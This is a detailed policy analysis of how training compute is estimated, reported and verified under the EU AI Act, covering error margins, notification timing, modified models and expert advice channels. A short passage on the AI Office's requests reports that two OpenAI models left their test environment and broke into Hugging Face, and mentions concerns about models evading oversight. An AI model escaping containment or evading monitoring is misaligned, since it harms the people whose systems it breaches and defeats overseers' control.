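Suppose an engineer checks the training step against the chip records, which show 6.3 million H100 hours, or about 4,000 chips running for 66 days. She doesn't have a utilisation figure, so she uses the 50% from the Commission's examples and gets 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips actually reached 40%, which gives 9.0 × 10^24 and matches the first calculation.

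Averaging the two estimates wouldn't have solved the problem, because it mixes a good estimate with a bad one. Their harmonic mean is 1.0 × 10^25, exactly on the threshold. The engineer should look up the measured utilisation. If she doesn't, the company may still make the right decision by accident, because her inflated figure for the training step alone and the true total are both above the threshold.

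### What the 30% margin allows

The Commission asks for an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Orrick notes that this margin was new in the final text. The AI Office's April draft accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5%, the same limit that the Frontier Model Forum recommends. That limit suited small omissions, such as the operations that add a constant to each result, but would have been little help to a developer who had to guess utilisation before training started. The Commission explains why developers need a margin but not why it chose 30%.

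For a reported 1.5 × 10^25, the margin runs from about 1.05 × 10^25 to 1.95 × 10^25, so the company in the example can be confident that its model is above the threshold. A reported 9.6 × 10^24 is less conclusive, because the true figure could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. The margin includes the threshold for any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25.

The guidelines have no rule for those cases. The most natural reading is that the developer compares its best single estimate with 10^25. The margin limits how inaccurate that estimate may be, but it doesn't raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25 or lower it to 7 × 10^24. A developer this close to the threshold would do well to replace its assumptions with measurements, since it can usually count parameters and tokens with an error far below 30%.

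An honest estimate within the margin can still be on the wrong side of the threshold. The engineer's estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 was about 20% too high, which the Commission would accept. An underestimate is more serious for the regulator. If she had assumed 40% utilization when the chips reached 50%, she would have reported 9.0 × 10^24 for a training run that took 1.1 × 10^25, and that error is also within the margin.

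The 30% error margin gives developers some room to choose convenient assumptions. A company whose true total is 1.25 × 10^25 could pick a low value for every uncertain quantity and report 9.7 × 10^24, which is within 30% of the true total. The requirement to use its best judgement forbids this, but an outsider could prove a violation only from the company's records.

A company can't use the margin to justify leaving out a whole category of computation. In the example, the true total is 56% higher than 9.6 × 10^24, the figure that excludes discarded data. Even if the total had been only 20% higher, the company would have known that its figure was too low and could hardly have called that figure its best judgement.

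### Rounding and number formats

Developers report training compute in a notification to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25. They should round only after comparing the unrounded total with the threshold. Totals of 9.96 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 both round to 1.0 × 10^25, but only the second exceeds the threshold.

Each operation counts once, whatever number format the chip uses. An 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one, although it is less precise and a chip can do it about twice as fast. The Frontier Model Forum uses the same rule because it considers capability to depend mainly on the number of operations. Erben and colleagues agree that, for the same number of operations, the format makes only a marginal difference.

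Another convention, which the Commission does not allow, would count operations in proportion to the energy they use. Erben and colleagues cite figures for BitNet, an experimental design with one-bit parameters, whose arithmetic uses about 1/38 of the energy of 16-bit arithmetic. At that ratio, the 6 in the formula would shrink to about 0.16, and the total for the 100-billion-parameter training run would fall from 9.0 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^23.

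Number format affects the hardware-based formula through H, but it doesn't appear in the architecture-based one. If the company in the example had trained with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, its 6.3 million H100 hours would represent about 1.8 × 10^25 operations instead of 9.0 × 10^24. When a chip runs programs in different formats at the same time, Erben and colleagues recommend using the top speed for the smallest format. This may overstate the total, but it won't leave out any computation.

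### Records that let someone else repeat the sum

The Commission expects developers to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty in their result. The AI Office may ask for this documentation. It made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

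Someone else can repeat the calculation only if the company reports its inputs as well as the total and the method. The architecture-based method requires the number of active parameters, the number of frozen ones, the tokens processed in each stage including repetitions, and the typical length of the texts. The hardware-based method requires the type and number of chips, the hours for each stage, the number format and the utilisation, with a note on how the company measured it. Erben and colleagues also suggest writing out a formula for each training stage and linking every input to its source document.

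For synthetic data, the company should record the size of the model that generated it, the number of tokens that model read and wrote, and how many the filter rejected. These figures are easy to log at the time but hard to reconstruct later, especially if the company deletes the rejected text to save storage.

Too much detail is also a problem. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and a regulator could do little with a separate log for each chip. Erben and colleagues think regulators should accept the average number of chips in use, their average utilisation and the total running time.

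### Common errors

Most mistakes leave a recognisable trace in the result.

| Error | Effect | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a speed as a total | The figure has no connection to the length of training | The unit is "per second", or the calculation contains no time |
| Leaving chip time in hours | 3,600 times too low | Model H would come out at 1.8 × 10^20 |
| Assuming that chips run at top speed | Roughly 2 to 5 times too high | Utilisation is near 100%, but 20% to 60% is normal |
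| Using the top speed for the wrong number format | Half or double the true figure | The two methods differ by a factor of about 2 |
| Using all the parameters of a mixture of experts | 15 times too high in the earlier example | The result is far above the hardware-based estimate |
| Counting repeated data once | 164 times too low for Model G | The result is far below the hardware-based estimate |
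| Using 6 × P for generated text | That step is 3 times too high | The calculation includes a backward pass that never took place |
| Counting only the synthetic data kept | 36% too low in the example near 10^25 | The generation log lists more tokens than the calculation |

Someone can innocently assume that a chip runs at top speed, because some monitoring software defines "GPU utilisation" as the share of time that the chip is doing anything. A chip can be busy 98% of the time and still reach only 40% of its top speed, and the correct figure for the formula is 40%.

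Even specialists can confuse total compute with computing speed. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a law firm's summary from July 2025, defines training compute as a cumulative number of "floating point operations per second (FLOPs)", which is a speed. The summary states the thresholds themselves correctly, but a client who took the definition literally might compare the threshold with the speed of its cluster. The 4,000 H100s in the example have a combined top speed of about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which would seem far below the threshold, since reaching 10^25 FLOP per second would take about ten billion H100s.

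The last error in the table is the hardest to find by comparing methods. If the company generated its synthetic data on other chips, both methods correctly give 9.0 × 10^24 for the training run, so comparing them doesn't reveal that another 6 × 10^24 is missing. A reviewer would have to ask where the 3 trillion tokens came from.

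## Attaching duties to the number: notification, exceptions and checks

The AI Act and the Commission's guidelines set out a procedure that covers when a developer must report its training-compute total, how it can object to the consequences, and what happens if it doesn't report it. The company in the earlier example, whose model takes 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP including the discarded synthetic data, would have to go through the whole procedure.

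### From the estimate to the notification

A developer has to notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will. Developers usually know well before the model reaches it. The Commission says companies allocate chips before a large training run, so it expects them to estimate the cumulative compute before pre-training starts and to notify it if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP.

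Suppose the company commits its 4,000 chips on 1 March and starts pre-training on 10 March. Generating the synthetic data has already taken 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the training run will add 9 × 10^24. The company knows on 1 March that the model will exceed the 10^25 threshold, so it has to notify by 15 March. The running total won't pass the threshold until about 8 April. If the two-week period started then, the deadline would be 22 April, when the run is about two-thirds complete.

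The notification has to include the estimate and a description of how the company calculated it, including any approximations.

A developer whose estimate is below the threshold doesn't have to notify, but it must keep tracking its actual and expected compute for as long as the model exists. Suppose the company had used no synthetic data, so that its model took only 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A year after release, it plans a round of reinforcement learning that will take another 1.5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25. The two-week notification period probably starts when the company approves the plan. The Commission treats the original developer's later work as part of the same model, even after release, though a lawyer could object that recital 111 mentions only work done "prior to deployment".

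### Why the trigger is the commitment of resources

Erben and colleagues list six "knowledge points" in a model's development, at which the developer becomes progressively more certain of the final compute.

| Stage | Timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of notifying then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | A rough design and the most compute it could use | Very high uncertainty |
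| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | The architecture, rough size and amount of data | Still substantial uncertainty |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A design tested on smaller models | The method may still change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration and the chips reserved for it | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | The first measurements of actual use | The developer has already committed the money |
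| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | The final total | Too late for prevention |

They recommend the fourth point, when the developer commits its resources. By then the developer has a reliable estimate of the training compute but hasn't yet used most of it. An earlier trigger would produce notifications about models that companies never train, and a later one would lose the early warning that makes a compute threshold useful.

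The exact lead time is uncertain. The study's table puts this point days to two weeks before training, while its summary gives one to three weeks in one place and three to four in another. Companies keep their development processes secret, so the experts relied on limited public information and informal conversations with employees. The difference matters mainly if the regulator wants to act before training starts, since training takes months and leaves time to prepare for testing the finished model. The Act doesn't guarantee that the regulator can act that early. In the example, the 15 March deadline falls five days after the run begins.

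A notification this early also contains little information about risk, since there is no model to test. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest two further reports, one after training and one when the model is final. The guidelines don't require this sequence, although the AI Office encourages informal contact during training.

Some developers may soon have no clear moment of commitment, because a company that continuously updates one model accumulates compute without a distinct training run. Erben and colleagues would start the notification clock when the company commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. They also asked for a clear standard of "reasonable certainty". The guidelines require notification when a developer can reasonably foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely", but they give no probability, so lawyers could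 disagree about whether a company that sees a 40% chance must notify.

### Arguing that the model is an exception

A developer can use its notification to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof, and the Commission will check whether the developer's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The developer should support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if the model isn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises the developer to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the architecture, the training data and the tools the model will use. On 15 March the company in the example would have only forecasts, perhaps extrapolated from smaller versions of the model. Erben and colleagues expect this to be hard to argue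 before training, but suggest that a developer could compare its model's design with those of existing models.

The argument should become easier to make for a model of a given size as the frontier advances, because the Commission compares each model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. A model at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP presumably has a better chance than one at 10^26, though high test scores could outweigh the advantage of its lower compute.

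The Commission does not accept safety measures as a ground for exemption. If a model could assist a cyberattack but the developer's filters block such requests, the Commission considers that the model still poses a risk, which the developer has to keep assessing and reducing. The filters can count towards that duty. This seems right, because a developer that escaped classification by installing a filter would also escape the duty to check that the filter still worked.

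If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it has to send the developer a draft decision and let it see the file and respond. The duties apply from when the model meets the legal condition, which on a literal reading is about 8 April in the example, and they continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify again if the facts change substantially, for example if the finished model is much better than forecast.

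### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can designate a model above the threshold if the developer failed to notify the Commission. The duties start on different dates in the two cases, so that developers cannot gain time by failing to notify.

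| Route | When the duties begin | How the developer can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer notifies that the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP | When the model meets the condition | Arguments submitted with the notification |
| The Commission designates a model whose developer failed to notify | Also when the model met the condition; the developer may face a fine | The guidelines describe no reassessment |
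| The Commission designates a model for equivalent capabilities or impact | When the Commission informs the developer | A request for reassessment after six months, based on new reasons |

A developer whose model is designated for its capabilities or impact can ask for another reassessment six months after an unsuccessful one. The guidelines give no such option to a developer that notified and had its forecast-based arguments rejected. That developer might have much better evidence a few months later, when it can test the model.

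### Companies that modify someone else's model

Thousands of companies fine-tune models that others built. Making all of them responsible for a complete model would be impractical and usually unfair. The Commission therefore treats a company as legally responsible for a modified model (its "provider", in the Act's terms) only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

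The threshold is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 10 billion parameters and 6 × 10^23 for one with 100 billion. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, a company that trains all of a dense model's parameters exceeds a third of the original training compute only if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means more than 5 trillion. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level.

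Suppose a software company downloads an openly published model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the company trains it further with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than a third of the original compute (3 × 10^24), it becomes the provider of the modified model. It has to document its own changes and training data, but not the original developer's work. The original training compute counts toward the new model's total, which is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company should also notify the Commission.

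If the company uses only 2 × 10^24 FLOP, it stays below a third of the original model's training compute and doesn't count as the provider under this test. But the modified model has a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. The original developer isn't responsible for another company's changes, so it isn't clear that anyone has to notify the Commission. This gap can arise whenever the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission could still close it in a particular case, because the one-third test is only indicative and the Commission can designate models as posing systemic risk.

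A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fallback figure. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) otherwise. Both figures are based on an original that only just reached the relevant threshold, so they are usually stricter than a third of the original's actual compute. For an original trained with 10^26 FLOP, a third is about 3.3 × 10^25, ten times the fallback. A company that modifies such a model has good reason to ask the original developer how much compute it used.

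A company that modifies a model with systemic risk heavily enough to become the provider of the modified version must notify the Commission, and that version keeps the systemic-risk classification. According to the Commission, the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

Incorrect cross-references make the guidelines harder to apply. For the meaning of "training compute" in the one-third test, the guidelines refer the reader to paragraph 115, which is about enforcement, instead of paragraph 118, which contains the definition.

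### The proposal for 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed a lower figure for deciding when fine-tuning should count towards the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110, which did not mention fine-tuning. They suggested counting it only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. They thought counting all fine-tuning would be impractical, since it typically takes less than 1% of the original compute and one website alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

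Their summary makes this figure sound like a measurement of how much fine-tuning improves models, but they derived it from data on pre-training. The data came from the 2022 Chinchilla paper, a study of scaling laws. Pistillo and Villalobos put the random variation in a model's prediction error at about 1%, so they looked for a drop of 2%, large enough to be 95% confident that the model had really improved. In the scaling law they used, error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The required increase in compute is therefore:

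0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%.

The result depends heavily on how precisely researchers can measure the error. If the random variation were 0.5% instead of 1%, a drop of 1% would be enough, and the same formula would give about 7%. A detectable improvement also may not be important, and the Commission's test requires a significant change.

Fine-tuning can also matter at much lower levels of compute. The paper plots three families of fine-tuned models whose test scores changed noticeably, although fine-tuning took less than 10% of the training compute in every case. It also cites a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos reply that fine-tuning mostly sharpens narrow skills and rarely adds general ones. That is a reasonable basis for a rule about generality,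 but a safety law may be meant to catch narrow skills in biology or hacking.

The Commission gives even less evidence for its own figure. It expects a modification above one third to change a model significantly, but cites no experiment. The guidelines also don't say how to treat a company that modifies the same model repeatedly, so the proposal's rule on adding up several rounds would be a useful addition. Another study for the Joint Research Centre instead proposes classifying modified models by how their behaviour has changed.

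### How a regulator could check the figure

This procedure depends almost entirely on what the developer reports. Erben and colleagues distinguish between developers reporting too little compute for a model and failing to report the model at all.

For the first problem, Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both calculation methods, whereas the Commission accepts either. They would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten between the two results as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the regulator can't use the comparison to catch a company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.5 × 10^25. The regulator could add a third estimate based on the energy used in training, which developers have to document. But all three estimates would rely on the developer's own information, so a developer determined to deceive the regulator could make them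 agree.

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, whose billing records would be a more independent source. These records show how many chips a customer had, for how long and how they were connected, which is often enough to recognise a large training run. They give only an upper limit on the training compute, though, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. In the example, the records would show 6.3 million H100 hours. At the normal utilisation of 20% to 60%, that could be anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the regulator would still need the developer's utilisation figure.

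The larger obstacle is legal. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives the regulator access to such records. They suggest a voluntary version in which a developer asks its cloud company to confirm its figures. This wouldn't help much when the two belong to the same corporate group.

To find undeclared models, regulators could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also keep a map of large chip clusters and their owners. The revoked Executive Order 14110 included versions of both ideas. Few organisations own enough chips to train a model above the threshold, so even an incomplete map would shorten the list of companies to ask.

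Test scores are another way to check reported compute, because a model that scores unusually well for its reported figure might deserve a closer look. But if McCandlish is right that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, an honest report from Anthropic would also look suspicious, as would one about a small model distilled from a very large one. A regulator can therefore use test scores to decide which reports to investigate, but not to prove that a figure is false.

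Employees can reveal what calculations miss, such as compute that the company used to generate synthetic data on other chips and left out of its total. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protection to people who report violations of it. In August 2026 the AI Office opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, along with complaint tools for the public and for companies that build on the models, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

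The most ambitious proposals would build the check into the hardware. Chips would log their own activity, inspectors would read the logs, and authorities would track where the chips went. Erben and colleagues think this could detect both kinds of violation, but the technology wasn't available when they wrote in 2025. The approach would also need cooperation from governments and chipmakers around the world.

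| Check | What it could reveal | Status in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for a developer's documentation | Inputs that don't fit the reported total | Power in force since 2 August 2026 |
| Whistleblower channel | Computation or whole models missing from reports | In use since August 2026 |
| Two calculation methods | Large errors | Recommended; the Commission requires one |
| Cloud companies' records | An upper limit on a customer's compute | Proposed; legal basis unclear |
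| Identification of large cloud customers | Who could be training undeclared models | Proposed |
| Map of large chip clusters | Who could be training undeclared models | Proposed |
| Comparison with test scores | Models that do unusually well for their reported compute | Proposed |
| Activity logs on chips | Under-reported and undeclared training | Proposed; technology not available in 2025 |

In a November 2026 open letter, several civil society groups and researchers asked EU leaders to develop the capacity to verify what developers report, including their compute. They argued that the strictest duties in the EU AI Act still depend on companies' own declarations, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

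### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office issued its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. The compute threshold therefore already helps determine who has to answer these questions.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's requests to AI developers in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they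 comply with copyright rules. Some developers of advanced models received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

Security was a more urgent concern than training compute that summer. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By late November, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. None of the reported questions concerned training compute; the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, what the companies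 had changed in response, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The incidents also raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), which no compute figure can settle. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In its guidelines, however, the Commission treats a model's life as starting when pre-training begins and expects developers to manage systemic risk from then on. A company that plans to sell its model in the EU would find it hard to argue that those duties start only at release, since it may have to notify the Commission before training begins. The case for applying the duties is weaker if the company never intends to release the model, however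 much compute it used.

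## Organising the route from experts back to policymakers

In the Commission's guidelines, the footnote on when developers can use the simple compute formula mistakenly sets a test that every model passes. The same sentence was in the AI Office's draft of April 2025 and was not corrected during a month of public consultation. An engineer who applied the test to a training run on long texts would probably have noticed the problem. People who only read a draft can easily miss this kind of error, so a regulator needs some experts to comment on the rule and others to apply it.

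### A cycle in five steps

The exchange is easier to manage if each step ends in a document that the next group can work from.

| Step | Who does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Policymakers | A written question that states the goal and the limits |
| Answer | Experts | Options, with the consequences of each and the experts' confidence |
| Try | Engineers and the regulator's staff | Results from applying the draft to real cases |
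| Decide | Policymakers | A rule, with reasons for following or rejecting the advice |
| Reopen | Either side | A date or an event that starts the next question |

The unsettled question about failed experiments could go through this cycle. In the earlier example, a company used 10^24 FLOP to generate each of five datasets and kept only the best. The Commission's annex doesn't make clear whether the other four are failed experiments, whose compute doesn't count.

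The AI Office would first write down what it wants from the answer. The total should reflect the computation that made the model more capable, and developers should gain nothing by relabelling their work. It would also state the limits, so that experts don't spend months on an option the law rules out. The Act's preamble already includes synthetic data generation, the guidelines can't change the 10^25 threshold, and a small company must be able to apply the rule from records it can easily keep.

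Suppose the rest of the training took 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The experts would report that counting all five datasets gives a total of 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, while counting only the chosen one gives 7 × 10^24. The first option penalises companies for careful research. The second has a loophole, because a company could split one large batch of samples into a hundred small "datasets", keep the best and call the others failed experiments. A third option would count every dataset that software compared automatically and leave out methods that engineers abandoned. The experts can be certain of the arithmetic and fairly confident about the loophole. They would also report that they don't know how often companies compare whole datasets, because companies seldom publish this.

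For the trial, an engineer at a developer and a member of the AI Office's staff could independently apply the draft to the same training records. If one gets 7 × 10^24 and the other 1.1 × 10^25, the rule isn't operational yet. Models with openly published training details, such as Tülu 405B, would suit a first trial, and developers could supply confidential cases later.

The regulator also has to repeat the trial whenever it edits the text. The guidelines' example of an image-sharpening model contains a mistake because the Commission narrowed the condition on outputs but kept the old reasoning.

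Officials then choose an option and explain why. The Commission did this once, in a footnote explaining that it raised the lower threshold to 10^23 FLOP because research models didn't represent what the Act should cover. Critics can dispute that reason without having to guess what it was. Officials should also state what would lead them to reopen the decision. For the five datasets, that might be the first notification in which the answer determines whether a model crosses the threshold.

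### What makes advice usable

*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash et al., 2003) examines how environmental and agricultural programmes connect research with decisions. It concludes that advice is most likely to have influence when the people concerned consider it relevant to a decision they face, scientifically credible, and legitimate, meaning that the process was fair and respected different interests. Improving one of these can make another worse. For example, the engineers who manage large training runs can describe them most credibly, but they work for the companies that the rule will burden, so other groups may not accept a process that relies on them.

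The relevance of expert advice depends partly on timing. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP. This was of little use for the July guidelines, because guidelines can't change a number in the Act. The recommendation could still be useful if the Commission prepares a delegated act, which can change it.

In *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) distinguishes between experts who widen or clarify a policymaker's options and experts who argue for one of them. He considers both roles legitimate, but objects when experts present a political preference as if it followed from the science.

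Erben and colleagues give policymakers a wider choice by describing three ways of keeping the threshold current and the drawbacks of each. They also recommend a specific threshold. They write that there is "no immediate clear answer" and that 10^25 may be reasonable, depending on the regulator's goals, but they recommend 10^26 because they think the lower number would catch too many models. They state this reason openly, so the recommendation isn't the disguised advocacy that Pielke criticises. But how many is too many depends on the regulator's capacity, which they list as an open question.

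The experts could instead have estimated how many models each threshold would cover and how many staff it would require, and left the choice to the Commission. Officials with little time may still want a recommendation. The experts can give one after the options, and say which of their own assumptions about goals and budgets it depends on.

### The existing channels

Policymakers already have several ways to get technical answers. After legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the Joint Research Centre carried out an internal study with two outside experts. The study concluded that the rules on general-purpose models needed further scientific work, so the centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025, working closely with the AI Office. The pool produced six reports and commented on the draft guidelines.

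These experts had ten months, which was enough time to compare methods in detail, but the AI Act gave them no power to demand developers' records. Erben and colleagues had to rely partly on informal conversations with employees. They write that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. Each report also states that it doesn't necessarily represent the Commission's position, so the experts are free to disagree with the Commission, which can reject their advice without explaining why.

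The public consultation was faster and more open. From 22 April to 22 May 2025, the AI Office invited answers from developers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups, academics and public authorities. It planned to publish the guidelines in May or June, which would have left less than six weeks to consider the answers. The member states saw a revised version on 30 June, and the Commission adopted the guidelines on 18 July, eight weeks after the consultation closed. Because the AI Office had published specific numbers and worked examples, respondents could object to particular points. But they chose what to disclose, and a company has little reason to volunteer figures that would justify a stricter rule. The Commission says in the guidelines that it took the responses into account, but it doesn't answer them one by one.

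Industry bodies have the best access to training data because their members produce it, but they also choose their own questions. Erben and colleagues based their measurement guidance on the Frontier Model Forum's, which they describe as a consensus among several leading developers. They disclose this, but it means the two documents aren't independent. Their agreement on counting every number format equally, for example, supports that method less than it would if Erben and colleagues had started from scratch.

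The nearest federal equivalent in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its staff test models under voluntary agreements with developers, so they can see things outside academics can't. They could advise a state on what its compute definition should include, but the state would not have to follow or answer that advice.

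Regulators can also buy expertise. The Commission has hired outside specialists to help it recognise signs that models are evading human oversight, according to The Irish Times (2026). One of them is METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of advanced models. A regulator can specify what it needs in a contract, but the public may never see the resulting advice.

The table compares the main channels, including the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum, two European bodies that started work in June 2026. The Advisory Forum represents industry, civil society and academia.

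| Channel | Who asks | Who answers | Access to confidential data | Independence from developers | Speed | Is a reply owed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JRC expert pool | The JRC and the AI Office | 15 outside experts | No power to demand it | Outside experts who spoke for themselves | Ten months for six reports | No |
| Public consultation | The AI Office | Anyone with relevant expertise | Whatever respondents choose to share | Not required; developers took part | One month to respond, eight weeks to the final text | No individual replies |
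| Scientific Panel | The AI Office, national authorities or the Panel itself | Up to 60 experts, usually three for each task | On request, for the three experts on the task | Members can't work for AI providers | The AI Office decides on requests and alerts within two weeks | A decision on each alert; reasons if it refuses an information request |
| Advisory Forum | The Commission | Industry, civil society, academia and EU agencies | No special access | Mixed by design | Two meetings from June to November 2026 | No |
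| Industry bodies | Their members | The members' engineers | The best, but they decide what to share | None | Whenever members agree | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The federal government | Government staff | Through voluntary agreements | A government body that relies on developers' cooperation | Varies by project | No |

### What became of the advice on compute

The guidelines list the JRC's pool, the consultation and "other experts" among the sources the Commission took into account, but they don't say who suggested what. Comparing the compute study with the April draft and the July guidelines gives some clues.

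| Advice from Erben and colleagues | AI Office draft, April 2025 | Commission guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notify when the company commits its chips, before pre-training | Estimate pre-training compute before the run, and notify if it is above the threshold | The same, but estimate cumulative compute |
| For the 10^25 threshold, count compute that directly contributes to parameter updates | Count training and whatever feeds directly into it | Use the experts' definition for the 10^23 threshold and a broader one for 10^25 |
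| Leave out the generation of reusable synthetic data | Include it | Include it unless the data is public |
| Leave out the training of models that only generate data | Not mentioned | Leave out the training of parent models in distillation |
| For a mixture of separately trained experts, count only the largest | Add them all up | No specific rule for such mixtures; count the training behind combined weights |
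| Allow a margin of error | Accept approximations that change the result by less than 5% | Accept estimates accurate to within 30% |
| Require two calculation methods | Accept either | Accept any method that is accurate enough |
| Define how certain a developer must be before it notifies | No definition | Notify if crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely" |
| Raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 | No change | No change; this needs a delegated act |

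The AI Office had already proposed in April that developers estimate compute before the training run, although this looks like the clearest case of the Commission following expert advice. The Office cited recital 112 of the AI Act, which says that developers allocate computing resources in advance and can therefore know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. The experts and the officials may have drawn the same conclusion from the law.

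In April the AI Office asked only for pre-training compute, because developers might not know before the run how much post-training would add. In July the Commission asked for the cumulative total instead. Erben and colleagues had argued that a company can estimate its total reliably once it commits its chips, and this may have persuaded the Commission. The 30% margin would then have made the broader estimate easier to provide.

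The best evidence of a direct connection is that the July guidelines contain the experts' phrase "directly contributing to parameter updates", which does not appear in the April draft. The experts had proposed computation that fits this description as the definition of cumulative compute, for the 10^25 threshold, but the Commission made it the whole definition only for the 10^23 threshold.

Even the shared phrase doesn't prove that the Commission took it from the experts. The published version of the study may differ from the advice that officials received in spring. Its reference list includes web pages that the experts consulted between 8 and 10 July, after the member states had seen the revised guidelines, and the editors' note describes the guidelines as "recently published". The editors also thank the AI Office for its inputs to the studies, so the phrase could have come from the officials.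 A respondent to the consultation may also have suggested it to both the experts and the officials.

The Commission also didn't necessarily ignore advice when it decided differently. It may have considered leaving out synthetic data and decided that recital 111 didn't allow it. The proposal to raise the threshold had no effect on the guidelines because the Act sets the number, and the Commission can change it only by a delegated act.

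The experts also asked questions, some of which the Commission answered in its guidelines. They asked whether the threshold should find the leading models or every model above a fixed level of capability. The Commission replied, in effect, that "high-impact capabilities" doesn't refer to a fixed level. The experts asked what information would be useful in a notification, and the Commission chose the compute estimate and the method behind it. They also asked when a modified model becomes a new one, and the Commission answered with its one-third test.

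The guidelines leave two questions about resources open. The experts asked how many models the authorities could evaluate thoroughly and whether the authorities could pay for ablation studies, which remove one training technique at a time to measure how much it contributes. These studies would show how quickly better algorithms are reducing the compute needed for a given ability, but the experts considered them too expensive to run themselves.

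A dated copy of the advice and a short list of the Commission's responses would have settled most of the uncertainty about the advice's influence. The experts would also have learned whether each of their failed arguments was rejected because of the evidence or the law.

### The Scientific Panel's rules

Members of the Scientific Panel can require the AI Office to make a decision, a power that the JRC's pool lacked. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works.

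The Commission chooses up to 60 members through an open call, for renewable terms of two years. If suitable candidates apply, every EU country, as well as Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, gets one to three members. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission prefers the one from the underrepresented gender. Suitable candidates who don't get a place go on a reserve list. The Commission's list of current members includes 11 from other countries, one fewer than the maximum.

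Members can't work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any interest that others could reasonably see as a conflict, including relevant interests of close family, and the Commission publishes these declarations. The declaration is an important safeguard because the ban applies to members personally, and the regulation doesn't clearly exclude someone whose employer tests models under contract with a developer.

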